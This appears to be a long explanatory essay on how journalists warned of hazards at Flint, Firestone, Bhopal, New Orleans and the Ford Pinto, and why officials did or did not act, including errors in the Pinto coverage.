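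Each resident let the water stand for at least six hours and then filled three bottles: one as soon as the tap opened, one after 45 seconds of flushing and one after another two minutes. The team published results as they came in. Flint Water Study's *Lead testing results for water sampled by residents* gave a 90th percentile of 25.2 ppb of lead for the first 252 samples. After the scientists excluded homes that were not on the city's supply, the final figure was 26.8 ppb for 268 homes. About 17 percent exceeded 15 ppb. The median was only 3.5 ppb, but there is no known safe level of lead.

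These residents had volunteered, and people with bad water may have been more likely to do so. But only 12 percent of the homes were known to have lead service lines, and the rules require 50 percent, so the results should have looked better than those of a proper official test. Pieper and colleagues later estimated that a sample with the required half would have shown about 32 ppb. Walters and Edwards co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent check on their work, but it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and gives the methods in detail.

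Wurfel replied that old houses contain lead pipes whatever the source of their water. The scientists could not refute this from the lead levels alone, because nobody had run the same test before the switch, but the phosphate in the samples was more informative. Water from a building near the treatment plant contained no detectable phosphate, which confirmed that Flint was not adding any. Yet 99 percent of the residents' samples contained it, more than 15 months after the city had stopped supplying phosphate-treated water. The scientists concluded that it came from the old crust crumbling inside the pipes. Lead also tended to be higher where iron and phosphate were higher, as expected if all three came from the crust. When the team resampled many of the same homes after the return to Lake Huron water, lead levels had fallen.

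Guyette's role was unusual for a journalist. City officials thought his work for an advocacy group reduced his objectivity, and he admitted he was walking a line between reporting and activism. He said the team therefore needed its testing to be "bulletproof", and that he would also have published a reassuring result. Critics did not have to trust Guyette, because the laboratory analysed the bottles and the numbers were public. Nancy Kaffer, a columnist at the *Detroit Free Press*, said the memo and the lead tests helped other reporters cover a very technical subject that many experts would not discuss with her, even on background.

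Evidence from children's blood tests followed in late September. A team led by Mona Hanna-Attisha, a Flint paediatrician, compared results for more than 1,700 young children. The share with elevated lead had risen from 2.1 to 4 percent across the city since the switch, and to more than 6 percent in some poor neighbourhoods. A state health official said the water could not be the cause, but the *Detroit Free Press* analysed the state's own data and found the same pattern. The county declared a health emergency on 1 October. A week later Governor Rick Snyder announced that Flint would return to Detroit's water, and the city reconnected on 16 October.

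### Seventeen months of exposure

Residents drank river water for nearly 18 months. Guyette's story appeared more than 14 months after the switch to the river and about three months before the return to Detroit's water, so its benefit was to shorten the exposure. Nobody can say by how much, but the city had planned to use the river until a new regional pipeline was ready.

The harm may have been worst at the beginning. *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* places the increase in children's blood lead in June to August 2014, immediately after the switch. If this is right, the memo came out about a year after a warning would have done the most good.

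The size of the increase is still disputed. *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* favours an estimate that average blood lead rose by about 0.5 micrograms per decilitre, or 20 percent, which is similar to the ordinary rise from winter to summer. Some of Flint's doctors reply that blood tests understate how much lead children absorbed. The share of Flint's young children with elevated lead fell over the long term, from 5.4 percent in 2011 to under 2 percent in 2019, so later stories about a whole city of poisoned children probably exaggerated the effect on the average child. But the alarm was justified, because the water in many homes was well over the federal level for lead and officials had denied it.

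Reporters also missed what was probably the deadlier hazard. After the switch, an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people catch from contaminated water droplets, killed at least 12 people in the county and sickened 79 others. City, county and state officials argued for 15 months over a possible link with the river without telling the public. The *Flint Journal* learned of this through freedom of information requests, but only after the deaths. Residents could see and bottle the brown water, but the pneumonia cases were scattered among hospitals, and only health officials could count them.

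### Why the national press came late

Jackson traced when news organizations covered Flint and whom they quoted. The *New York Times* published its first substantial story on 25 March 2015, eleven months after the switch and two days after the city council voted 7 to 1 to press for a return to Detroit's water. The story quoted several residents but gave six paragraphs to the mayor and the emergency manager, who said the water was safe, and one sentence to the council. It did not mention General Motors' decision. Apart from pieces by Al Jazeera America and on *The Atlantic*'s website, national outlets then largely ignored the city until the autumn. Most began covering it in October 2015 or as late as January 2016, when the state and President Obama declared emergencies.

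Flint's population is 57 percent black, and about 40 percent of residents are poor. Jackson argues that national editors did not treat these residents as credible witnesses about their own tap water, and waited for doctors and scientists to confirm what they said. He attributes this partly to newsrooms having few black or Hispanic journalists. When newspapers and broadcasters later looked for heroes, they singled out Edwards, Hanna-Attisha and Walters. No major national outlet that Jackson examined called an individual black resident a hero, although black pastors had organized months of protests.

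Editors gave other reasons. Matt Purdy of the *Times* said the paper's Midwest staff had been busy covering police shootings and the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri. Margaret Sullivan, then the paper's public editor, was unconvinced, and thought serious investigative reporting after the March story might have shamed officials into acting much earlier. Marty Baron of the *Washington Post* agreed that his paper could have done more sooner.

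Jackson's study is a close reading of the coverage of one city and does not compare Flint with a similar town whose residents were mostly white, so it cannot show how much of the delay was due to race. National attention also might not have worked in 2014. Local reporters covered the complaints from the start but didn't persuade the state, perhaps because their stories generally set a resident's description of the water against an official's statement that it met the standards. Readers had no way to decide between the two. The governor's aides, however, needed little persuading that something was wrong. In October 2014, after the General Motors story, two of them wrote privately that Flint should return to Detroit's water, and one called it an urgent matter.

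The complaints lacked a measurement, which would have been quick to obtain. Handing out and collecting the kits took little more than two weeks in 2015. If a newspaper had paid a laboratory to test a few hundred taps in the autumn of 2014, when General Motors stopped using the river water, it could have had an answer about a year before the city switched away from the river. Complaints of foul water don't usually justify that expense, but these came with corroded engine parts and a recent change of supply, which together made testing worthwhile.

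### Firestone: a pattern in court files

A tire defect is harder to establish by testing, because the great majority of tires will be fine. Reporters investigating Firestone worked from past crashes.

In November 1999 Anna Werner, of the Houston station KHOU-TV, was calling her regular sources when a lawyer mentioned a woman who had died after the tread peeled off her tire. *Local Heroes* (Shepard, 2000) describes how Werner then asked one plaintiff's lawyer after another for similar cases. By January she and her producer, David Raziq, had about two dozen cases, in which nearly 30 people had died. The cases involved Firestone's ATX tires on the Ford Explorer, a popular sport utility vehicle that tended to roll over when a tread came off.

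The team had noticed that the two dozen failures kept involving the same tire on the same vehicle, although so few failures among more than 14 million tires might mean nothing. Werner asked Joan Claybrook, a former head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, about the pattern. She guessed that there were twenty times as many cases. Werner also interviewed a former Firestone worker, who said that people in his factory, under pressure to meet quotas, had sometimes used rubber that was too old.

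KHOU broadcast a nine-minute report on 7 February 2000. Raziq said the team could not yet prove a defect, so they asked whether there was a problem. This was a sensible way to publish an incomplete finding. Many viewers added to the evidence by ringing to say that the same thing had happened to them, and the station gave out NHTSA's telephone number. Firestone accused the station of falsehoods.

Others had seen parts of the pattern earlier. In 1996 a rival Houston station reported on three such crashes, one of which killed a local television reporter, but it did not follow up. By the end of that year people had filed at least 15 lawsuits, according to Claybrook's testimony for Public Citizen, the consumer group she then led. Courts barred the lawyers from sharing what they learned about the tires, and many cases ended in confidential settlements.

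The regulator was also warned in July 1998, when Samuel Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, e-mailed NHTSA about 21 failures of these tires, 14 of them on Explorers. The House Committee on Commerce (2001) found the message in the agency's files, apparently unanswered. Boyden telephoned in 1999 with dozens more incidents, again without result. NHTSA screened 40,000 to 50,000 complaints a year and had only 46 about these tires from the 1990s. Mark Skertic of the *Chicago Sun-Times*, who was working on a similar investigation, called the agency in January 2000. An official told him that people would report a problem if there was one.

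A reporter can tell from a handful of lawsuits that a pattern exists, but not how big it is. Firestone knew much more. In March 2000 a court ordered the company to hand over its records to a Texas lawyer, who counted nearly 1,100 complaints of tread separation and 57 lawsuits, according to a television transcript in Roberts & Roberts' *Media Coverage*. By the House hearing in September, investigators had counted about 1,800 claims. Claybrook's multiple was therefore too low for claims, but would have been far too high for KHOU's 30 deaths.

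Complaints about the tires, nearly all from Texas, started to reach NHTSA in March. The agency began looking into them that month and opened a formal investigation on 2 May. The national press took little interest until the summer. On 31 July KHOU reported that Ford was already replacing Firestone tires in Venezuela, and *USA Today* published a set of articles two days later. NHTSA suggested a recall on 4 August, and Firestone announced one on 9 August. It covered 14.4 million tires, of which about 6.5 million were still in use.

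*Firestone Tire Recall*, a report for Congress (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001), puts the deaths known to NHTSA by January 2001 at 148. Complaints had risen from 46 to about 4,300. These figures cannot show how fast tires were failing, because publicity prompted people to report old crashes and some complaints were duplicates. The differences between factories are better evidence of a defect. Firestone's plant in Decatur, Illinois, made 17 or 18 percent of the tires but accounted for 57 percent of the tread separations in 1999. Publicity in 2000 could not have caused that difference. After an engineering investigation, NHTSA found a defect in other Firestone tires that the company had declined to recall.

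KHOU's report came roughly 19 months after Boyden's e-mail and six months before the recall. Nearly 30 people had already died, and others died between the broadcast and the recall or while waiting for new tires. But the report came early enough to warn drivers whose tires would have failed later. The chairman of the House hearing called the broadcast the catalyst for the recall. Claybrook gave more weight to the news from Venezuela, which in her view forced Ford to demand Firestone's claims data. Both accounts are plausible, since the broadcast produced the complaints that led to the investigation, and the overseas replacements made it hard for Ford to deny a problem at home.

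### The TREAD Act

Congress responded within three months with the TREAD Act of 2000, which requires makers of vehicles and equipment to send NHTSA early-warning data, including property damage claims and any deaths or serious injuries that a defect may have caused in the United States or abroad. The act also provides for up to 15 years in prison under certain conditions, and NHTSA raised the maximum fine for a series of violations from $925,000 to $15 million. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) put the reporting duty into effect in July 2002. Such a rule would have required Firestone to disclose the rise in claims that KHOU could only infer from a few lawsuits.

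The data has had some effect. Safety Research & Strategies' *The Number of Tire Age Recommendations Grows* mentions that the same manufacturer later recalled 250,000 tires, apparently because its early-warning figures looked bad. However, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002) pointed out that the Act does not require insurers, plaintiffs' lawyers or safety groups to report. These groups had noticed the Firestone pattern and told KHOU or the agency about it.

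NHTSA already had Boyden's e-mail, so more data would not have helped in that case. The Inspector General found that the agency had no set method for analysing complaints. For example, it received six complaints in four months about airbags that failed to open in a 1998 sedan, all involving injuries. Its analysts recommended an investigation, but the agency did not open one, even when the total reached 24. In 2015, after General Motors had recalled cars for faulty ignition switches, the Inspector General audited the same office again. Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015) reported that weak data analysis and too few trained staff were still hampering the office's work, 13 years after manufacturers had been told to send in their figures.

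## What makes officials act, and warnings that were ignored

NHTSA had a warning about Firestone tires for two years before it suggested a recall. It did so two days after *USA Today* published its articles on the tires. Officials often act before the public has read anything, and they have ignored accurate warnings that reached a national audience. These cases do not fit the usual explanation, that a story angers the public and the public forces officials to act.

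### Reform without outrage

In *The Journalism of Outrage* (1991), Protess, Cook and colleagues use the name "Mobilization Model" for the usual explanation of why officials act. They surveyed more than 900 investigative reporters and editors, most of whom believed it, and tested it on six investigations.

The team, based at Northwestern University, persuaded journalists to tell them about forthcoming stories so that they could question the public and policymakers before and after each one appeared. Researchers normally learn of an exposé only when it is published, too late to find out what people thought beforehand. The team also followed each investigation from its start in the newsroom to what officials eventually did. The cases included "Wasted Time", a Chicago television series about toxic waste at a university, and "Dialysis: The Profit Machine", a *Philadelphia Inquirer* investigation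 of clinics that treat kidney failure.

In the six cases, officials did not consistently do more after the stories that changed public opinion most, though they should have if outrage drives reform. In most cases, officials announced reform proposals before the full story was out, so readers' anger at it cannot have been the cause. *Media and agenda setting* reports a 1983 experiment by some of the same researchers, Cook, Tyler and colleagues, with a similar result. After a single media report, both the public and government policymakers changed their views of how important the issue was, but the change in public opinion did not seem to produce the change in policy.

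Contact between reporters and officials seems to have mattered more. A reporter investigating a hazard has to ask the responsible agency about it, often weeks before publication. The official then knows that a story is coming, and can announce a remedy and appear in it as the person solving the problem rather than the one who let it continue. Some journalists went further and worked with officials on what should be done. Protess and colleagues call this coalition journalism, and concluded that contact between reporters and officials often influenced policy more than publication did.

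The investigations sped up reform in all six cases, and in five the problem became a priority for officials. The researchers distinguish between formal discussion (such as hearings), action against particular people or companies, and changes to laws, regulations or administration. This distinction is useful for safety because a hearing about a dangerous product may not lead to any repairs.

Problems may persist even after officials take them up. WBEZ's *Dialysis an experiment in universal health care* (2010) describes a later investigation by Robin Fields of ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. After a year of reading documents and interviewing more than 100 people, Fields found systematic failures in American dialysis centres, where one patient in four died within 12 months of starting treatment. CBS News' *Kidney dialysis industry accused of maximizing profits over patients* (2025) reports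 that a third of clinics failed federal performance standards that year. The companies deny putting profits ahead of patients. Care might have been worse without the *Inquirer*'s work, but officials had known about the problem for two decades and had not solved it.

The case against the Mobilization Model also has a weakness. Officials may act before publication because they expect voters to be angry, and a survey cannot detect anger that they have prevented. The threat of public anger could therefore influence officials a good deal. In a later survey experiment, Americans who read more informative articles about failing infrastructure were more willing to pay for prevention and to punish local leaders who had neglected it. However, researchers gave them the articles, and most voters never read that far into a story about infrastructure.

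Other research has not settled how far the findings extend. In *Agenda-setting as politics* (1991), Ettema, Protess and colleagues traced the issue of international child abductions among the press, the public and policymakers, and concluded that nobody could predict how such an issue would develop. In 2004 Raphael, Tokunaga and Wai examined two American television exposés whose targets had gone to court. They found that interest groups and government agencies were largely responsible for the reforms that followed, which fits the earlier result. But a 2013 review of the field by Michelle Wolfe, Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner found that scholars had done little to study how the media affect policy. Older quantitative work had often assumed that the public paid attention to whatever the press covered.

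According to Protess and colleagues, reform needs a workable policy, a favourable political climate, and officials who recognize a real problem. Their evidence comes from six American investigations by newsrooms that officials were likely to respond to. Rajkumar Keswani, who wrote for a small weekly in Bhopal, a city in central India, lacked this advantage.

### Keswani's warnings about Bhopal

The Bhopal factory belonged to a majority-owned Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company. It made pesticides from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly poisonous liquid that turns to gas at about 38°C and can react violently if contaminated. Making MIC required phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War.

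Keswani knew no chemistry when he began. A friend who worked at the factory, Mohammad Ashraf, had told him that leaks there could be dangerous, and in December 1981 Ashraf died after inhaling phosgene at work. Two men the company had fired then helped Keswani get manuals and confidential reports. Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rajkumar Keswani, Journalist Who Predicted Bhopal, Dies of Covid* recounts that he learned MIC gas was heavier than air. A leak would therefore tend to stay near the ground, where people lived.

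This took nine months. On 26 September 1982 Keswani published his first article, in the Hindi weekly *Rapat*, under a headline that was a plea to readers to save the city. In a second article, on 1 October, he compared Bhopal to a city at the mouth of a volcano. On 5 October a valve at the factory leaked, exposing 18 people to a mixture that included MIC. By Keswani's account, thousands of people fled the neighbouring slums and stayed away for eight hours. In his third article, on 8 October, he called the leak a sign of things to come.

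The leak should have made the warning more believable, but it killed nobody. Keswani recalled in *Bhopal gas tragedy look back* (2015), a CNN-IBN interview, that the police registered no case and the local press hardly covered the leak. Jaising writes in *Rajkumar Keswani's warning about a gas tragedy in Bhopal* that Keswani sent a letter to Arjun Singh, the state's chief minister, in November 1982 and never received a reply. He also petitioned the Supreme Court, which sent only an acknowledgement.

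He persuaded some members of the state assembly to raise the matter. The minister responsible told them that he had visited the factory and that curtains of water would contain any leak. When members asked why the state did not move the factory, they were told that it was not a piece of stone. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, attributes a similar assurance to Singh himself.

After a year away from Bhopal, Keswani published another, longer warning in about June 1984 in *Jansatta*, a larger Hindi daily. This time he quoted at length from a report by three safety inspectors whom Union Carbide had sent from America in May 1982. They had found 61 hazards, 30 of them major, according to Tehelka's *The Night Bhopal Was Poisoned In Its Sleep* (2008). Sinha, in *The Bhopal Marathon*, adds that 11 of the major ones were in the MIC and phosgene units, and that the inspectors warned of a major release of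 poison.

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate (MIC) escaped from a storage tank and spread over Bhopal. The official count of immediate deaths is 2,259, and other estimates are much higher. Keswani's first article had appeared about 26 months before the leak and his last six months before it, a far longer lead time than reporting on the Boeing 737 MAX or Flint's water gave anyone.

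### Why nobody acted

Keswani's articles revealed the danger to people living around the factory, who could not have known what was in the tanks. The articles also drew attention to dangers that the authorities already partly knew about. Union Carbide had its own inspectors' report, and Indian officials knew about the earlier accidents. One official, M. N. Buch, had asked the company in 1975 to move the plant because housing was growing up around it, but he soon left for another post.

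*Rapat* had very few readers, which Keswani gave as one reason for his failure. *Twenty Years On* (2010), a paper written for a 2004 conference in Bhopal, adds that Hindi newspapers had little influence on Indian policymakers in 1984, when only the English-language press commanded attention. It leaves open whether an English-language campaign would have made a difference. The Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity for the survivors, says that the *Indian Express*, a national English-language daily, did pick up the 1982 warning. The size of the audience cannot explain why officials who had received Keswani's letter or heard the assembly debate did nothing, though it could explain why nobody held them accountable.

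Keswani also thought that people could not believe him because nothing like the disaster he predicted had ever happened. This is plausible, and resembles the reluctance to fear the worst that Turner found before other disasters. Sinha suggests that Keswani's style may have put people off, since his letter to the chief minister compared the city's future to Hitler's gas chambers. The comparison probably did not help, but the 1984 article quoted the company's own inspectors and was also ignored.

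The company's power is another possible explanation. Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide* attributes the public's indifference to Union Carbide's pervasive influence in the city, and Keswani believed that officials had colluded with the company. Both sources are hostile to Union Carbide, and a minister may protect a large factory for its jobs and investment without being corrupt. The minister who had vouched for the plant in the assembly also could not act without admitting that he had been wrong.

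Cost was a serious obstacle only to moving the factory. Repairs and proper staffing would have been much cheaper, but the company was cutting staff. According to Sinha, it cut the crew of the MIC unit from twelve to six between 1980 and 1984 and its maintenance staff from six to two. Keswani (2010) quotes the plant's manual, which required staff to keep the MIC below 5°C by running the refrigeration continuously. The company switched the refrigeration off, saving $37.68 a day on coolant, or about $14,000 a year. It had already saved $1.25 million a year through measures such as cutting 335 jobs. Refrigeration might only have slowed the reaction in the tank, but even that would have given people time to get away.

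The authorities paid attention after thousands of people had died. Sanjoy Hazarika, who covered the disaster for the *New York Times*, argues that persistent reporting afterwards helped bring about important new public checks on technology.

### "Washing Away"

In June 2002 the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* published "Washing Away", a five-part series on what a major hurricane would do to the city. *In Harm's Way* (McQuaid and Schleifstein, 2002) explained that the levees held back most storms, but the land beneath them was sinking. Any water that got in would be trapped in the city for months. The *Sun Journal*, a Maine newspaper, later recalled the predictions that 200,000 people would be unable to leave, that thousands would drown, and that survivors would wait on roofs with little food or water.

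Schleifstein had spent years trying to interest his editors in the idea, which one of them called "disaster porn". He replied that 100,000 residents did not own cars and ought to know how little chance they had of getting out in time. Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, a little over three years after the series, and flooded most of the city.

This warning reached a large audience in a widely understood language. Rutten (2005) points out in *A warning sent but left unheeded* that National Public Radio and the *New York Times* reported the same danger at about the same time. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that, weeks before the storm, *U.S. News & World Report* had called the city "more vulnerable today than ever". Scientists had been saying much the same, so the coverage mostly amplified their warnings.

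The reporters missed the faulty design of some of the city's floodwalls. They expected storm water to pour over levees that had sunk too low, according to the Gateway Journalism Review. This happened in places, but investigators found that the faulty design had caused some floodwalls to break before the water reached the top. If the government had responded to the series by raising the levees, those walls could have remained as weak as before.

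Raising the levees would also have been very expensive, since 200 to 300 miles of them stood on sinking ground. Politicians would have had to find the money for a storm that might not come for decades. This excuses the state of the levees, but not the city's lack of an adequate plan for evacuating people without cars when Katrina came. Finding buses and drivers would have cost far less. Some residents may have heeded the series, since some of those who drove away in time had presumably read it.

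### Heeded and ignored warnings compared

The table sets these two failures beside Firestone and Flint, where officials did eventually act.

| | Firestone | Flint | Bhopal | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act | NHTSA and the companies | City and state | State government and Union Carbide | Congress, Army engineers, city and state |
| Possible remedy | Replace the tires | Return to Detroit's water | Repair the plant or move it | Strengthen levees, arrange transport |
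| Press coverage before action or disaster | Houston television, then *USA Today* | Local press and radio, a few national outlets | *Rapat*, *Jansatta*, reportedly the *Indian Express* | Local paper, national radio and press |
| Known victims before action or disaster | Dozens of deaths | Children with lead in their blood | One dead worker | None from the predicted flood |

Repeated coverage and pickup by larger outlets do not distinguish the warnings officials acted on from those they ignored. Keswani published three articles in two weeks and returned to the subject in 1984, and the *Times-Picayune* ran its series over five days. New Orleans had national coverage, while Flint had little before the city changed its water. *USA Today* may have hastened the Firestone recall, but NHTSA had already been investigating for months. More attention probably helps, as most reporters assume, but these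 cases provide little evidence for it.

A cheap remedy is also not enough to make officials act. Flint went without corrosion treatment and the Bhopal plant went without refrigeration, though both measures were cheap. There is better evidence that officials need a remedy they can adopt quickly, one of the conditions Protess and colleagues identified. Flint had such a remedy because it could go back to Detroit's water.

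The evidence is strongest for the importance of an authority that is able and willing to act. Inferring that officials were willing from the fact that they acted would be circular, but in two of the cases we know what some of them thought beforehand. The minister in Bhopal had publicly declared the factory safe. Two of the Michigan governor's aides privately wanted Flint to stop using river water, but that happened only a year later, after the children's blood tests.

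This delay points to the clearest difference in the table, which is whether reporters could identify people the hazard had already harmed. They could in Firestone and Flint, and also when the FAA grounded the MAX and when Ford recalled the Pinto. This pattern is discouraging for early warning, because by the time a hazard has many known victims, a warning is already late. These cases don't show whether victims move officials by arousing sympathy or by proving that the danger is real. If proof matters more, a good measurement could persuade officials to act before anyone is hurt. Union Carbide's safety report was evidence of that sort and failed to do so, though only one side of the argument was eager to publicize it.

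Four cases are too few to decide this, and they are not a fair sample. Keswani's articles are famous because the disaster happened. If the state had forced Union Carbide to repair the factory in 1982, hardly anyone outside Bhopal would have heard of the articles. According to Jaising, when Keswani accepted a national journalism award in 1985, he said that he might be the first person to win it for such a spectacular failure, and that nobody would have noticed if he had succeeded.

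## Errors and false alarms: the Ford Pinto and later cases

Indian officials ignored Keswani's accurate warnings, but American officials, companies and car buyers have acted on warnings that were partly or wholly wrong. The most disputed of these warnings was about the Ford Pinto. The reporter described a real defect, but he greatly overstated the number of deaths and misread the document that made his story famous.

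### What Dowie alleged

In the autumn of 1977, Mark Dowie's *Pinto Madness*, published in Mother Jones, accused Ford of knowingly selling a car in which people would burn to death. The article reported that Ford had planned the Pinto in just under 25 months instead of the usual 43. To save time, the company ordered its factory tools while engineers were still developing the car. The fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, a few inches from the bumper. A rear-end collision could tear away the filler pipe and push the tank into four bolts on the axle housing, puncturing it. Any spark could then light the fuel.

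Dowie wrote that Ford had crash-tested the Pinto more than 40 times, and that the tank had ruptured in every test above 25 mph unless engineers had modified the car. Eleven of the tests came before production began, and only three cars passed, each with an added part: a one-dollar plastic baffle, a piece of steel, or a rubber bladder inside the tank. Ford used none of these in the cars it sold. Dowie also accused the company of lobbying for eight years to delay a federal standard on fuel leaks, and blamed the Pinto for 500 to 900 burn deaths.

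Dowie had spent six months on the story and had internal Ford documents, accident reports and interviews with anonymous Ford engineers. Much of his material came from people involved in suing the company. According to *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires*, by the Center for Auto Safety, he used the files of the center, a consumer group that had received information from lawyers with Pinto cases. The philosopher John Danley writes in *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) that Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, claimed to be another major source. Copp was the main witness against Ford in the best-known lawsuit. Plaintiffs' lawyers can be excellent sources, as they were for KHOU on Firestone's tires, because they can force a company to hand over documents, but they look for documents that help their clients.

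The regulator, NHTSA, already knew something about the danger. The Center for Auto Safety had asked it to recall the Pinto in April 1974, citing three deaths and four serious injuries, but NHTSA did not act on the petition for three years. Insurers had also published crash tests in *Status Report* (1973) in which new cars from several makers leaked fuel when hit from behind at 36 to 40 mph, and a Toyota caught fire. For NHTSA, Dowie's article therefore mostly amplified existing warnings, though his evidence that Ford's own tests had revealed the weakness was newer.

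### From the article to the recall

NHTSA opened an inquiry in August 1977, as the article came out, and a formal investigation in September. Early in 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw. He was 13 in 1972, when the Pinto he was riding in stalled on a freeway and another car hit it from behind. Grimshaw survived with severe burns, but the driver, Lilly Gray, died. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981), the state's appeals court upheld the lower figure and called the conduct of Ford's management "reprehensible in the extreme".

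In May 1978 NHTSA made an initial finding that Pintos from the 1971 to 1976 model years were defective. *1978: Ford Pinto Recall*, a chapter in an engineering ethics textbook, reports that the agency concluded a Pinto hit by a full-size car could catch fire at closing speeds of 30 to 35 mph. On 9 June, five days before a public hearing on the finding, Ford agreed to recall about 1.5 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats.

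*PE10-031 Docket Submission* (Ditlow, 2011) reproduces the letter in which Ford told NHTSA that it still disagreed about the risk. Ford mentioned the bad publicity and the worry it had caused customers in a bulletin to its dealers. Dealers were to fit a longer filler pipe, a better seal and a plastic shield in front of the tank. Ford admitted to owners that these changes would not bring the older cars up to the standard of the 1977 models, the first that had to pass a federal rear-impact test. The recall cost the company about $20 million after tax.

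The recall came about nine months after the article and four years after the petition. Even then, dealers did not have the parts until September. The Center for Auto Safety counts six people who died in Pinto fires while owners were waiting for them, including three teenage girls in Indiana. A grand jury there indicted Ford for reckless homicide, but the trial jury acquitted the company in 1980. Dowie's warning came almost a year before the three girls died, which was enough time to fit a plastic shield.

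### The memo

People remember the charge that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn than to spend $11 a car. The figures come from a Ford memo on deaths from fuel leaks and fires after crashes.

| | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
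| Total benefit | | | $49.53 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.50 million |

Ford put the cost of the change at $137 million and its benefit at $49.5 million. Dowie wrote that Ford had waited eight years to improve the Pinto because this analysis showed that acting sooner would be unprofitable.

The memo's figures do not fit the Pinto, since they cover 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, while by Dowie's own account Ford was making about half a million Pintos a year. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained the discrepancy in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo dealt with vehicles from all American makers, and with fuel that leaks when a vehicle rolls over rather than when another car hits it from behind. Ford wrote it for NHTSA to argue against a proposed regulation.

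The $200,000 was also NHTSA's figure, rounded down from the $200,725 that the agency had published in 1972 as the cost to society of a road death. The $49.5 million was therefore an estimate of what the public would gain from fewer fires, not of what Ford expected to pay in lawsuits. Contrary to the popular version, the memo cannot have guided the Pinto's design, because it used a 1972 figure and Ford had started selling the car in September 1970.

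Dowie presented the memo as Ford's reason for not changing the Pinto, although he also reported that Ford had sent it to Washington and that the value of a life came from NHTSA. A careful reader could have worked out from those details that the memo was a lobbying document, but Dowie's interpretation was the one that spread. The Center for Auto Safety still describes a study showing that paying victims would be cheaper than changing the tank, and the textbook chapter calls the memo an analysis of redesigning the Pinto.

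Dowie's criticism of the arithmetic was better than his account of its purpose. He objected that Ford had assumed one serious burn injury for each death, when a specialist at a Californian burn centre estimated ten for each death. With 1,800 injuries instead of 180, the benefit rises to about $158 million, which is more than the cost, so Ford's own method would have justified the regulation.

There was also better evidence that Ford had put off safety improvements to the Pinto to save money. In April 1971 a Ford vice president chaired a meeting that discussed a report on complying with the proposed fuel standard, including the savings from deferring even minimal changes. Ford built Lilly Gray's car six months later. The report was evidence at the Grimshaw trial, but it puts no price on a human life, and few people have heard of it.

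### The number of deaths

NHTSA's investigators knew of 27 deaths in Pintos that had caught fire or leaked fuel after a rear-end collision. Dowie's range of 500 to 900 is 18 to 33 times as high. He called the lower figure conservative but did not show how it was calculated.

The agency counted only known cases, so its number may be too low. The federal database of fatal crashes, which began in 1975, gives a rough check, though it records whether a car burned but not whether the fire or the impact killed the occupants. *Polishing up the Pinto* cites a Ford analysis, discussed by Schwartz, of rear-end crashes with fire from 1975 to 1980. The Pinto's death rate in these crashes was 2.74 a year per million cars. With about two million Pintos on the road, this comes to five or six deaths a year, compared with the 70 or more that Dowie had predicted.

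Schwartz's comparison with rival cars is less favorable to Ford than many people who cite it suppose. The Pinto's overall safety record was ordinary for a small car. Its total death rate was 8.7 percent below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7 percent below in 1976. It had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars, against 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all cars. But its rate of rear-end crashes with fire, the danger Dowie had written about, was 2.74, which was 22 percent higher than the 2.24 for similar cars.

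Schwartz was wary of this last comparison. The Volkswagen Beetle, whose tank was at the front, lowers the average for the other cars, while the improved Pintos built from 1977 lower the Pinto's rate. If we take the figures as they stand, the worse tank caused about one extra death a year among two million cars, out of about 600 deaths a year in Pintos from all causes.

Some writers who corrected Dowie also made mistakes. A WardsAuto columnist, citing Schwartz, wrote that the Pinto averaged 310 deaths a year, but 310 was the rate per million cars. Fortune's *A radical look at auto safety* (2015), which summarizes an article by Malcolm Gladwell, describes the Pinto as engineered no differently from the Chevrolet Vega, the Toyota Corolla and the Beetle, but the Vega had passed rear-end crash tests that the Pinto failed. Errors about the size of the Grimshaw award have also persisted. Horvitz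 & Levy (2010), a law firm, pointed out that the *Los Angeles Times* had wrongly reported that an appeals court ordered Ford to pay the full $125 million.

### Why the tank was dangerous all the same

Dowie's account of the crash tests has held up much better than his death toll. Tamura describes a production Pinto that Ford ran into a fixed barrier at 21 mph. The filler neck tore out and a bolt punctured the tank. Another Pinto, with two reinforcing members added at the rear for $2.40, passed a similar test at 20 mph without leaking. Changes totaling $15.30 would have kept the tank safe in a collision with a large car at 34 to 38 mph. The car that hit Gray and Grimshaw was going somewhere between 28 and 37 mph.

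An appeals court has to resolve conflicting evidence in favour of the side that won at trial, so the Pinto opinion is not a neutral account. It states, for example, that no other American car had as flimsy a bumper. But Byron Bloch, a safety expert whom Dowie had quoted against Ford, testified at the Indiana trial that the bumper was similar to those on three rival cars, and that all of them were bad.

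NHTSA's crash tests did not depend on the plaintiffs' evidence. In one, a 1976 Pinto hit at just over 30 mph lost all its fuel in less than a minute. The recall is weaker confirmation of Dowie's story than the tests, because the agency had reopened the question amid the publicity he created, and Ford had reasons to settle the matter quickly whether or not the car was unusually dangerous.

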